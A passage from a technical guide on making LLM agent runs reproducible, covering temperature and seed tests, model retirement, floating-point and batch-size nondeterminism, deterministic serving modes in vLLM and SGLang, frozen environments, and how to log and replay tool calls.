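        outputs.append(reply.text)
    print(temperature, count_distinct(outputs))
```

The prompt should ask for at least a few paragraphs. A one-word answer may be the same at any temperature, and longer responses can start identically before they diverge, as in Thinking Machines Lab's test. If the temperature setting works, you should see close to 20 distinct outputs at temperature 1 and noticeably fewer at 0. If both temperatures give 20, the setting probably isn't reaching the model.

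The log helps to find where a setting was lost. The harness has to record the request just before it leaves the machine, since the configuration file shows only what the harness was meant to send. If the temperature is in the configuration but missing from the request, the client library or the harness dropped it. If it's in the request but has no effect, the router or the provider is at fault, and sending the same request directly to the provider shows which.

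Other settings need different comparisons. To test a seed, a developer can send 20 requests with the same seed and 20 with different seeds, all at temperature 1. OpenAI's Mars demonstration would have been informative if it had included this comparison. To test reasoning effort, a developer can compare the average number of reasoning tokens at low and high effort, because the texts will differ whether or not the setting works. This test would have exposed the problem with OpenRouter before June.

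A model can return 20 identical outputs without being deterministic. If each call had a 5% chance of producing something other than the usual output, all 20 would still match 36% of the time (0.95^20). Twenty matching outputs only make it unlikely that the chance is above about 14%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 matching calls. Spreading the calls over a day also helps, because server load can affect rounding, as the next section explains.

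The test is cheap compared with an agent run, so it can be repeated after every change of model, library or router. At OpenAI's price of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 40 responses of 500 tokens each, including reasoning, cost $1 plus a little for the prompts.

### When the pinned version disappears

Pinning a hosted model works only while the provider keeps the model running. OpenAI classes each model as active, deprecated or shut down. A deprecated model still works until its shutdown date, after which it is no longer available through the standard API.

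Retirement dates can arrive quickly. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, sixteen months after the date in its name. Anthropic gave two months' notice when it scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026. Cloud platforms sometimes publish a minimum lifetime, which makes planning easier. AWS has committed to keeping Opus 4.7 until at least 16 April 2027, and its *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 8 September 2027 as that model's earliest end date.

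Published dates can be wrong, though. OpenAI's list gave October 2026 for `gpt-4-1106-preview`, but a developer wrote in *Deprecation notice* that the model had already been removed in March. The developer also noticed that the list included the general name `gpt-4-turbo` but not the dated version it pointed to, so it was unclear whether the dated version would remain available.

OpenAI launched the `seed` parameter on two models, `gpt-4-1106-preview` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106`. The second was due to shut down on 28 September 2026. A team that recorded its seeds and fingerprints in 2023 can no longer use them for a live rerun.

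At that point only the log remains, so it has to contain the outputs as well as the settings. Reasoning is easy to miss, for example, because recent Claude models return it with the text left empty by default, and the harness has to request a readable summary when it makes the call.

Even if the harness logs the reasoning, a newer model may not be able to use it to continue the run. Anthropic lets only a few other Claude models read reasoning from Opus 5.5, and only on certain platforms. The harness can still replay the old run from its logged outputs, because replaying doesn't call the model.

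## Getting identical outputs from a model you serve yourself

If a model's weights are public, you can run it on your own GPUs and control things a hosted API doesn't let you control, including which requests run together and how the server does its arithmetic. This makes bitwise identical outputs possible, but you have to configure the server to produce them. With default settings, its outputs will vary at temperature 0, just as a provider's do.

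### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store most fractions in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238 rounds to 1240, so the order of addition changes the result.

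Language models don't have much more precision than this. Most run in BF16, a 16-bit format that holds between two and three decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers go first, the BF16 total is about 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 go first, the total is exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer. (The paper later appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.)

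### How a busy server changes the output

A GPU is most efficient when it works on many requests at once, so a server groups its current requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave as they finish, so the batch size varies with the server's load.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the batch size changes the order of addition. Suppose a GPU has two cores and your request needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If your request is alone, the software splits the sum between the cores to keep both busy, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If three more requests arrive, there are four sums to compute, so each core takes whole sums. Yours becomes ((a + b) + c) + d, even though the other requests' numbers never enter it.

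The resulting difference is tiny and usually harmless, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a reasoning model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a differently configured server, the same model at the same point gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead of "know".

Such flips are rare per token, but a single one can change the rest of the output. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server receiving six requests per second. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and hardly ever matched again after it.

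### Parallel threads are not the cause

People often mistakenly attribute differences between outputs to the GPU's parallelism. In this account, thousands of threads finish in an unpredictable order, and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues give a version of this explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes as an example of the mistake.

GPUs have an operation that works this way, called an atomic add. Running a language model normally doesn't use it, because kernels can combine partial sums in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bitwise identical results every time, even though many threads ran in parallel.

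Outputs vary between runs because the batch size varies, not because of thread timing. Moving the model to a CPU wouldn't solve the problem, because CPU servers also batch requests, and Thinking Machines Lab points out that their outputs vary with load too.

### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab fixes this by making every kernel batch-invariant, so that it adds the numbers for a given token in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Three operations in a typical model involve long sums and need new kernels.

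Normalisation is the easiest operation to make batch-invariant. It rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, which requires summing their squares. The batch-invariant kernel computes each token's whole sum on one core, so the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size. In a large batch, each core works through several tokens in turn. When a batch is too small to occupy every core, an ordinary kernel would split the sums to use the spare ones. The batch-invariant kernel leaves them idle, which loses little time because small batches finish quickly anyway.

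Matrix multiplication is harder to do efficiently. Each number in the result is a long sum of products, and the kernel divides the result into tiles, one per core. When the batch is small, there are fewer tiles than cores, so ordinary libraries split the sums across cores or switch to a GPU instruction that adds in a different order. The batch-invariant kernel uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch. Thinking Machines Lab estimated the speed loss at about 20% compared with Nvidia's own library. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on an H100 GPU, using matrix sizes from Llama 3.1 8B, and found a 63% loss at peak speed.

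Attention is the hardest operation to make deterministic. Each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so attention's sums run over the whole text so far. The server keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache. When an agent has a long history and the model is writing one token at a time, the sum is long and there is little other work to do in parallel, so the kernel has to split the sum across cores to be fast enough.

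The obvious rule is to use a fixed number of splits, say four equal ones. That fails because the same token can reach the kernel in different company. Suppose the model computes token 1,000 by itself in one run. In another run, the server processes it as part of a block of text that ends at token 1,200:

| Rule | Breaks in token 1,000's sum when it comes alone | Breaks when it comes in a block ending at 1,200 |
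|---|---|---|
| Four equal splits | 250, 500, 750 | 300, 600, 900 |
| Splits of 256 tokens | 256, 512, 768 | 256, 512, 768 |

With a fixed split size, longer text adds splits without moving the existing breaks. If the size is 256 tokens, token 1,000 always gets three splits of 256 tokens and one of 232.

The rest of the server has to preserve those breaks too. LMSYS gives an example from SGLang, which processes long prompts in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens. If two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, the default rule puts the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second into one chunk. Where the second prompt breaks then depends on the length of the first. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts prompts only at multiples of the split size, here 2,048 tokens.

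When Thinking Machines Lab repeated its Richard Feynman test with these kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical, whereas the earlier test had produced 80 different responses. In a separate speed test, generating 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the default kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

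### Using more digits instead

Yuan and colleagues tried a different remedy, which is to make the rounding errors smaller. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 server configurations, covering two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems:

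| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15% | 5.74% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60% | 6.00% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92% | 1.30% | 0 |

FP16 also uses 16 bits but uses more of them for significant digits. Reasoning models vary more because they produce much longer outputs, with more chances for a near-tie, and because their top two tokens are often very close. The first model's answer lengths had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5. But with only 30 problems, each answer counts for 3.3 points, so 9.15% is less than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1%, even though more than 90% of its outputs diverged.

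FP32 makes flips rare, but 2.2% of outputs on the larger set still diverged. FP32 also doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its outputs diverged.

Batch-invariant kernels can guarantee identical outputs, but only on a fixed machine. Higher precision reduces variation even when the GPU changes, though it doesn't guarantee identical outputs, so it is useful for a published benchmark that other people will rerun on their own hardware.

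### Switching on deterministic mode in vLLM and SGLang

The two most popular open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have batch-invariant kernels built in. You turn them on when you start the server:

```
VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1 vllm serve meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

python3 -m sglang.launch_server --model-path Qwen/Qwen3-8B \
    --attention-backend fa3 --enable-deterministic-inference
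```

vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for its mode, still labels the feature beta. It supports recent GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel and lists the models that the developers have tested.

On SGLang, it's worth choosing the attention kernel yourself, because the default may not let you reuse the KV cache between calls in deterministic mode. Reusing it saves a lot of computation for an agent, whose successive prompts overlap heavily. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the FlashAttention 3 (`fa3`) and Triton kernels support this reuse, but FlashInfer doesn't, and SGLang may select FlashInfer by default on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

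In LMSYS's tests, prompts that shared a long opening gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials with the default settings. Deterministic mode gave only one distinct output in every test.

### Where the built-in modes still fail

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that servers vary other things besides batch size, and that nobody had defined what a deterministic server must guarantee. They call a server deterministic if, with the model and server configuration fixed, any two requests with the same prompt and starting random state get identical token scores, bit for bit, and identical tokens at every position both outputs reach.

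The definition covers every way the server might rearrange its work, because it doesn't refer specifically to batches or caches. It also doesn't require the answers to be right, so a server that always returned zeros would be deterministic.

Qin and colleagues tested vLLM and SGLang in deterministic mode, each with two attention kernels. The tests changed the other requests in the batch, the size of the chunks and whether part of the prompt came from the cache. Another test compared tokens that the model had written one at a time with the same tokens processed in bulk as part of a prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched in every comparison. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four failed every kind of test:

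| Gemma 3 4B | Other requests | Chunk size | One at a time or in bulk | Cache reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

The bulk-processing column matters most for agents. A model writes its tool call one token at a time, and the harness then sends that text back as part of the next prompt. The server reuses its cached results for that text if it still has them, and recomputes them in bulk if it has dropped them to make room for other users. If bulk processing gives different numbers than token-by-token generation did, the agent's next step can depend on how full the server's memory was.

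This happens partly because some of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent text. FlashAttention 3 uses the longest sequence in the batch to determine whether it needs to apply that window, which affects how it divides up the sums. Another user's long prompt can therefore change the arithmetic for a short prompt in the same batch.

These failures are less alarming than they look in the table. The tests compared the raw scores for all possible next tokens, so a difference of one bit counts as a mismatch even if the model would pick the same token. Qin and colleagues say that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so its developers hadn't promised that Gemma 3 would work. These results are still a good reason to test the exact model and kernel you plan to use, including on text that the model wrote earlier in the conversation.

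Qin and colleagues also built their own server, Vosti, which selects its kernels once, at start-up. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A computer-checked proof covers its scheduling and caching, and a second tool proves that its kernels add in a fixed order. Both proofs assume that the compiler and the GPU behave as specified. Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode but is slower than SGLang's.

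### Cheaper ways to get the same guarantee

The built-in modes slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs deterministic output. Gond and colleagues measured a server producing 845 tokens per second for ten requests. When an eleventh joined, the total rose to 931. But if the eleventh needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415, 56% below 931.

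Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed and then checks them. Suppose the server has one token it knows is right and quickly generates three more. It then runs all four through the model in a single pass of fixed size, so the numbers are always added in the same order. If this pass produces the same three tokens, the server keeps them, along with the next token, which the pass also computes. If the second of the three differs, the server keeps the first, takes the second from the checking pass and discards the third. It also replaces the cached results with those from the checking pass, so that no rounding differences carry over. When one request out of eleven had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

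LLM-42 suits a shared server where a few requests need identical outputs, but it is much less suited to an evaluation where every request needs them. When Zhao and colleagues made all requests deterministic in their tests, LLM-42 was slower than ordinary batch-invariant kernels. It also had to discard 18% of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token goes through.

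Zhao and colleagues' own system, CoRun, keeps the fast kernels and fixes the batch size instead. It processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than in vLLM's deterministic mode. The dummy entries waste computation when few requests are running, so CoRun is a poor choice for one developer with one agent.

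*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Outputs still vary because the server selects a kernel and its settings based on the batch. The paper's system, Detent, analyses the selection code to find the few values through which the batch affects the selection (nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B). It replaces them with constants, then tunes the constants to the expected traffic. Latency per output token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal with Detent, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times with the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang.

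Xin and colleagues also measured how much load affects answers by giving SGLang 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. With the default settings, Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33. Detent's speed depends on how well its constants are tuned to the workload. In the worst case, constants tuned for a different workload made it 4.17 times slower than the right constants did.

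### Why the slowdown figures disagree

The published costs of deterministic kernels range from about a third to more than ten times, partly because each study measured something different:

| Source | What it timed | Reported cost | Time relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 256 requests, 8B model, one GPU | 34% slower on average | 1.34 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short outputs, 8B model, one GPU | 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
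| Gond and colleagues | Token generation with 11 requests, 8B model | 56% fewer tokens per second | 2.24 |
| Xin and colleagues | Latency per token, 30B and 70B models, four GPUs | 1.67 to 10.3 times | 1.67 to 10.3 |

A 56% drop in throughput is a bigger slowdown than the 62% increase from 26 to 42 seconds, because the drop means each token takes 2.24 times as long.

Load matters even more. Xin and colleagues measured their largest gaps when requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could handle them, so the queue kept growing and most of the latency was time spent waiting. When they gave each system only as much traffic as it could handle, the built-in modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they report.

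SGLang's deterministic mode has also become faster. Xin and colleagues found that it ran 1.76 times as fast on a 2026 version as on the older version LLM-42 was built on, so the 56% figure probably overstates today's performance loss. The only reliable way to estimate the loss for your own agent is to time its typical runs with the mode on and off.

A developer debugging one agent on a private GPU may not need special kernels, because the batch size never changes if the server handles one request at a time. The cache can still cause differences. Default vLLM's outputs matched in only 3 of the 14 cache tests that Qin and colleagues ran on Llama 3.1 8B. Turning off cache reuse or restarting the server before each run removes this source of variation.

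### Random outputs that repeat

With deterministic kernels, you can still sample tokens instead of using greedy decoding. Once the token scores repeat exactly, only the random draw can vary, and using the same seed makes it repeat too.

If a server uses one random number generator for the whole batch, the numbers your request gets can depend on the other requests. Suppose your request normally gets the first number in the sequence. If another request arrives just before it, that request gets the first number and yours gets the second. Each request therefore needs its own generator, which stays with it when it moves to a different place in the batch.

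SGLang does this with the seeded noise mentioned earlier. For each possible token, it generates a number u between 0 and 1, converts it to Gumbel noise with the formula −ln(−ln u), and adds the noise to the token's score. It then picks the token with the highest total. As in ordinary weighted random sampling, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability.

Take the agent from the first section, which is choosing between `rg`, `find` and `ls` at temperature 1. Suppose two seeds give this noise:

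| Token | Score | Noise, seed 1 | Total, seed 1 | Noise, seed 2 | Total, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rg` | 2 | 0.37 | 2.37 | 0.67 | **2.67** |
| `find` | 1 | 2.25 | **3.25** | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| `ls` | 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Seed 1 always gives `find` and seed 2 always gives `rg`. Over many seeds, `rg` comes up about 66.5% of the time, as it would with ordinary sampling.

Zhao and colleagues prove token by token that the whole output then repeats. Two runs with the same prompt and seed have the same scores and noise, so they pick the same first token. Both now have the same text, so the scores for the second token match too, and so on to the end. On an ordinary server, the argument fails at the first token where rounding changes the scores.

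In deterministic mode, SGLang uses a seed of 42 for any request that doesn't set one, so ten attempts at the same prompt will produce identical outputs unless the harness supplies ten different seeds. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top_p, but stayed the same when every request sampled with temperature alone. A server for repeatable runs should therefore use one sampling method for all requests.

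### A demonstration from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs outputs that are both varied and repeatable. The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at the same task, and a program scores them. Training makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable, so the attempts have to differ for there to be anything to compare. They also need to be repeatable, because otherwise it's hard to tell whether a change to the training code made any difference.

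Seeded sampling provides both. Xin and colleagues generated 512 rollouts at temperature 1 with each of three models, then ran them again with different requests in the batch and different cache contents. For every model, all 512 rollouts matched bit for bit. LMSYS repeated a whole training run of Qwen3-8B and got identical curves, which also required deterministic settings in the training software.

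Exact arithmetic can also improve training. One program usually generates the rollouts and another trains the model, and the two round differently, so the training program works with slightly wrong probabilities for the tokens the model picked. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch caused the model's reward to collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when both programs produced identical numbers, and also with a standard statistical correction for the mismatch.

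The slowdown from making training and inference numbers match exactly has shrunk quickly. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, a training run with exactly matching numbers reached a higher reward than the ordinary run but was 2.4 times slower. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, the run with Detent took 1.18 times as long per token as the ordinary run and reached a reward of 0.843, while the ordinary run's reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436.

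### What still breaks identity

All these guarantees apply to one fixed setup, and you can easily lose them by accident if you split the model across a different number of GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. One GPU might add four numbers in sequence, as ((a + b) + c) + d. If two GPUs share the work, each adds two numbers and they combine the results, which gives (a + b) + (c + d).

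They ran Qwen3-8B with fixed seeds in 12 configurations, using one, two, four or eight GPUs and three batch sizes. Ordinary kernels gave 12 different outputs per problem on average, and batch-invariant kernels still gave almost 8. Their solution adds numbers in pairs, following the same tree however many GPUs there are. This reduced the outputs to one per problem, but together with batch-invariant kernels it made the model 22% to 63% slower than normal.

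These systems have no comparable fix for a change of hardware or software. Different generations of GPU have different instructions for multiplying matrices, which can add numbers in a different order. *Stochastic CHAOS* also lists driver versions and library updates among the changes that can alter low-level arithmetic. A new version of vLLM or SGLang may include faster kernels that round differently, and even retuning Detent can change its outputs.

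The harness should therefore log each run's seed, the GPU model and count, the driver, the serving software's version, the number format and the attention kernel. It also helps to save the outputs and token probabilities for a few long reference prompts, then rerun those prompts after every upgrade to check whether old runs can still be repeated. The probabilities will often change before any token does.

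## Recording tool results and fixing the environment

A model that gives identical outputs for identical prompts will still behave differently if a tool returns something new. For example, if a weather forecast in the prompt changes between runs, fixing the seed and using deterministic kernels won't reproduce the earlier run. The harness therefore also has to control what its tools return.

To reduce variation in tool results, a harness can freeze the environment. It gives the agent a private copy of the files, databases and websites it works with, starts every attempt from the same copy, and runs the tools for real inside it. Alternatively, the harness can log what the tools returned in one run and return the same results later without running the tools.

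A frozen environment can handle tool calls the agent has never made before, while a log only has results for calls that were recorded. If an agent searched a codebase for `Paginator` yesterday and searches for `paginate` today, the new search works in a frozen copy of the code, but yesterday's log has no result for it. A frozen environment therefore suits evaluations, where a new model or prompt may lead to any sequence of tool calls, and a log suits repeating one particular run. A log is also often the only practical choice for a service you can't copy, such as a bank's payment system.

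*The Replay Gap* (2026) measured how quickly a log stops being useful when the model changes. The study switched models partway through some runs and kept the original model in control runs. After an early switch in one direction, the next action differed in 77% of the switched runs and 6% of the controls. In the other direction, the figures were 74% and 35%. An evaluation that scored the new model against the old log would have judged 92% to 97% of its later decisions against a state that never occurred.

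### What to freeze

| Part | How to fix it | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system, libraries and files | Start from a container image named by its digest | Processor speed and free memory |
| Database | Restore the same snapshot before each attempt | State held outside the database |
| Websites | Run a copy on your own machine | Pages or features nobody copied |
| Clock | Start every attempt at the same simulated time | Programs that get the time another way |

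A container image bundles a program with its files and libraries. Images usually have readable tags such as `python:3.12`, but a publisher can point a tag at a newer image at any time. A digest is a hash of the image's contents, so asking for an image by digest gets you either exactly that image or an error.

Resetting the environment between attempts matters as much as taking the snapshot. If the first attempt creates a calendar event and nobody restores the database, the second attempt starts with the event already there. Khatchadourian recommends resetting simulated state between attempts whenever the tools can change it.

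A time limit never expires if it is measured on a frozen clock. The tools should read the simulated time, while the harness uses a real clock for its own time limits.

Like a log, a set of saved web pages covers only what was recorded. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, does not use the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine because an agent that follows an unarchived link gets an error, and because the archive limits how fast anyone can make requests. *TimeWarp* instead runs working copies of its sites locally, including a shop where the agent can search 1.18 million items.

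*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) goes further and builds ten websites from scratch, each with a fixed seed for its contents and behaviour, so the same actions always produce the same pages. According to the paper, complete runs can still differ because the model may choose different actions.

### Random numbers inside a frozen environment

An environment can seem fixed and still contain randomness. Liu and Lu (2026) tested this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* using AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for tasks such as phone calls, email and music. They reran the agents' logged code from all 71 failed runs in a published set of 147, using fresh copies of AppWorld. No model was involved in the reruns, so the model couldn't have caused any differences from the original runs.

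A replay passed if its printed output, database changes and test results all matched the original, twice in a row. When Liu and Lu used the seed and time limit they had reconstructed from the declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When they also reset Python's random number generator before every interaction, 68 passed.

Most of the failures came from logging in. AppWorld draws a random expiry time for each login token, so a token's text depends on how many random numbers the program has already used. All 41 runs with at most one login passed under both methods. Of the 30 runs with more than one, only 1 passed with the declared settings, compared with 27 after the resets.

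Four of the runs that failed with the declared settings had matching output and test results but left different rows in the phone app's database, including different password-reset codes. AppWorld's tests check whether the agent did the task, so they don't cover those codes. The difference would matter only if a later step used one of them.

Another run passed every check under both methods, but its state still differed between them. With the declared settings, it logged in 20 times and received 20 different tokens. With the resets, AppWorld drew the same expiry time at every login and issued the same token 20 times. The original run's log also contained only one token.

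Liu and Lu then added a few steps to log out with the latest token and try to use the first one. With the declared settings, the first token could still add a playlist. With the resets, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the app refused the request. Resetting the generator at every step made these old runs match, but it would be a bad default for a new environment because it can produce identical values where they should differ.

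You can test a snapshot by restoring it several times and comparing the copies. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) restored each snapshot five times and compared hashes, and all 144 checks passed. When one field in a copy was changed as a test, the comparison detected it in all 45 cases. But comparing copies can't reveal something the snapshot left out, a limitation noted in the paper. If the snapshot omits the state of the random number generator, all five copies omit it and still match. It's safer to continue from each copy with a few more actions, including one that uses a random number, and compare the results.

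### Variation from the harness's own code

Even with a frozen environment, the harness can add variation of its own:

| Source | Fix |
|---|---|
| Parallel tool calls finish in a different order | Add results to the prompt in the order the model requested them |
| File listings arrive in a different order | Sort them |
| Prompts contain timestamps or random IDs | Leave them out, or log them and reuse them on replay |
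| Retries and time-outs | Log every attempt and its outcome |
| A model summarises old context | Log the summary as a model output |
| A model plays the user | Log each reply |
| A model grades the run | Save the trajectory and log the grader's prompt and output |

Sorting parallel results is enough when the calls only read data. If two calls write to the same file, the order in which they run affects the file's contents, so the harness should run them one at a time.

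The simplest rule for timestamps and IDs is that ordinary harness code may not generate them. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an agent framework that applies this rule. Its code may not read the clock, draw a random number or create a random ID directly. It takes the time from a logged event and IDs from a deterministic generator. ActiveGraph doesn't check the code in advance, so a violation shows up only when a strict replay produces a different event. The pre-release debugging tool agentrr instead logs each clock reading and random draw, along with the model and tool calls.

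Retries are harder to spot because a successful one doesn't show in the final result. Mustahsan and colleagues list them among the sources of variation in evaluations, along with time-outs and exponential backoff, which makes the harness wait longer after each failed attempt. A replay should take "timed out after 20 seconds" from the log as the outcome of that call rather than start a new timer, because a logged answer arrives almost instantly and the call would never time out.

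Context summaries are easy to log if the harness requests them itself. But a provider can also shorten the context on its own servers, and then the logged prompt doesn't exactly match what the model received. *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, the documentation for Bernstein, a program that coordinates agents, describes a partial solution. During deterministic runs, Bernstein sends Claude a request not to compact the context automatically, and it logs any change it can detect. If a provider doesn't report such changes, Bernstein logs that it can't detect them, so that nobody takes an empty record as proof that nothing changed.

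Simulated users are models that play the customer in tests of support agents, so their replies vary like any other model output. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the complete state, including the effects of earlier tool calls, just before each simulated reply. A tester can then restore that state and try a different reply.

Running a model grader ten times on one saved trajectory shows how much the grader varies by itself, with no need to replay the agent.

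### What to put in the log

The log needs one entry for each time something crosses a boundary. An entry for a tool call might look like this:

```
order: 62                 # position in the run
parent: 60                # the model output that requested this call
retry_of: 61              # an earlier attempt that timed out
kind: tool                # or model, clock, random, user, grader
request: get_balance(account="A")
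settings_sent: {timeout_seconds: 20}
versions: {harness: 4f2a91c, tool: 2.3.1}
response: {balance: 200}
error: none
time: 2026-12-01T09:14:07Z
```

The harness should record the request and settings it actually sent, for the reasons given in the section on hosted models. It should save the response as raw text before parsing, so that you can fix a faulty parser and rerun it on the same text.

Errors need their own field in the log because a failed lookup is different from a lookup that found nothing. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, gives the example of two data centres that together need to supply 600 kW. One has 400 kW available and the record for the other is missing. A common coding shortcut treats the missing record as zero, so the program reports a shortage of 200 kW that may not exist. If the log stores failed lookups and lookups that found nothing as the same empty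 response, every replay would repeat this mistake.

Retries also need to stay linked to the call they repeat. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that logs both calls to a model library and the web requests those calls produce. Older versions counted both as model calls, so their totals were too high. Newer versions give the web requests a shared ID, and count and replay only the original call.

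The order field records the sequence of events, and the parent field records what caused each one. When calls run in parallel, one can follow another in the log even though the two are unrelated. ActiveGraph also stores a parent for each event. In Nakajima's example, an agent that researches companies for investors produced 671 events, and a reader can trace each claim in its final memos back to the model call that produced it.

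Most version numbers stay the same throughout a run, so it makes sense to store them once. Song keeps a separate list of the versions of the prompts, models, tool definitions and graders that a team released together, and each run's record points to that list.

Nothing should rewrite a log entry once the harness has written it. Khatchadourian's software replaced the tool outputs with empty lists in the logs of cases where the agent's decision had changed between trials. Those were the most interesting cases, and their logs no longer contained the evidence the agent had seen.

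Storing the whole prompt with every model call wastes a lot of space, because each prompt repeats the previous one. If the context grows by 5 KB a step for 40 steps, the full prompts take up 5 + 10 + ... + 200 = 4,100 KB, or 4.1 MB. Storing only what each step added takes 40 × 5 = 200 KB. Over 400 steps, the totals are 401 MB and 2 MB, because the total size of the full prompts grows with the square of the number of steps.

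The harness recovers a prompt from the smaller log by joining the additions. It should save a hash of each full prompt so it can check the result. When a summary replaces the earlier history, the harness has to store the whole new prompt once and then go back to storing additions.

### Finding the right entry

During a replay, the harness code runs again, and the replay software has to find the logged answer to each call the code makes. The simplest method is to return the entries in order, but Song shows how easily this fails. If a new prompt makes the agent read the policy before the customer's submission, the agent's first call is for the policy but returns the submission. The test then fails even though either order is fine.

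There are three better methods:

- The *nth call* method counts calls to each tool separately, so the second call to `get_balance` gets the second logged balance.
- An *exact key* is a hash of the whole request, and a call gets an answer only if its hash is in the log.
- A *normalised key* is also a hash, but the software first removes or standardises details that don't affect the answer.

Suppose the log contains an order lookup, `get_order(17)`, then a balance of $200, a refund of $50 and a second balance of $150. The table shows what each method returns if the new run differs in one way:

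| Change in the new run | Entries in order | nth call | Exact key | Normalised key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the balance before the order | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Looks up order 18 | Wrong | Wrong | No match | No match |
| Sends a new random request ID | Right | Right | No match | Right |
| Skips the first balance check | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

"No match" is the correct result for order 18, because the log has no data on it. The order-based methods return order 17's data without warning, which is much worse.

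In the last row, returning the entries in order answers the refund call with the first logged balance. The other three methods answer the refund correctly but then return a balance of $200 instead of $150. The two balance requests are identical, so even an exact key matches the earlier answer. Song matches on the simulated state of the session as well as the normalised arguments. A crude version adds the number of changes made so far to the key, which is enough to distinguish the balance before the refund from the balance after it.

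Checking for unused entries when the replay ends also helps. NovaFabric treats a leftover response as an error, which would expose the skipped balance check. *Chronicle* checks the number of calls to each logged tool, which would also catch it.

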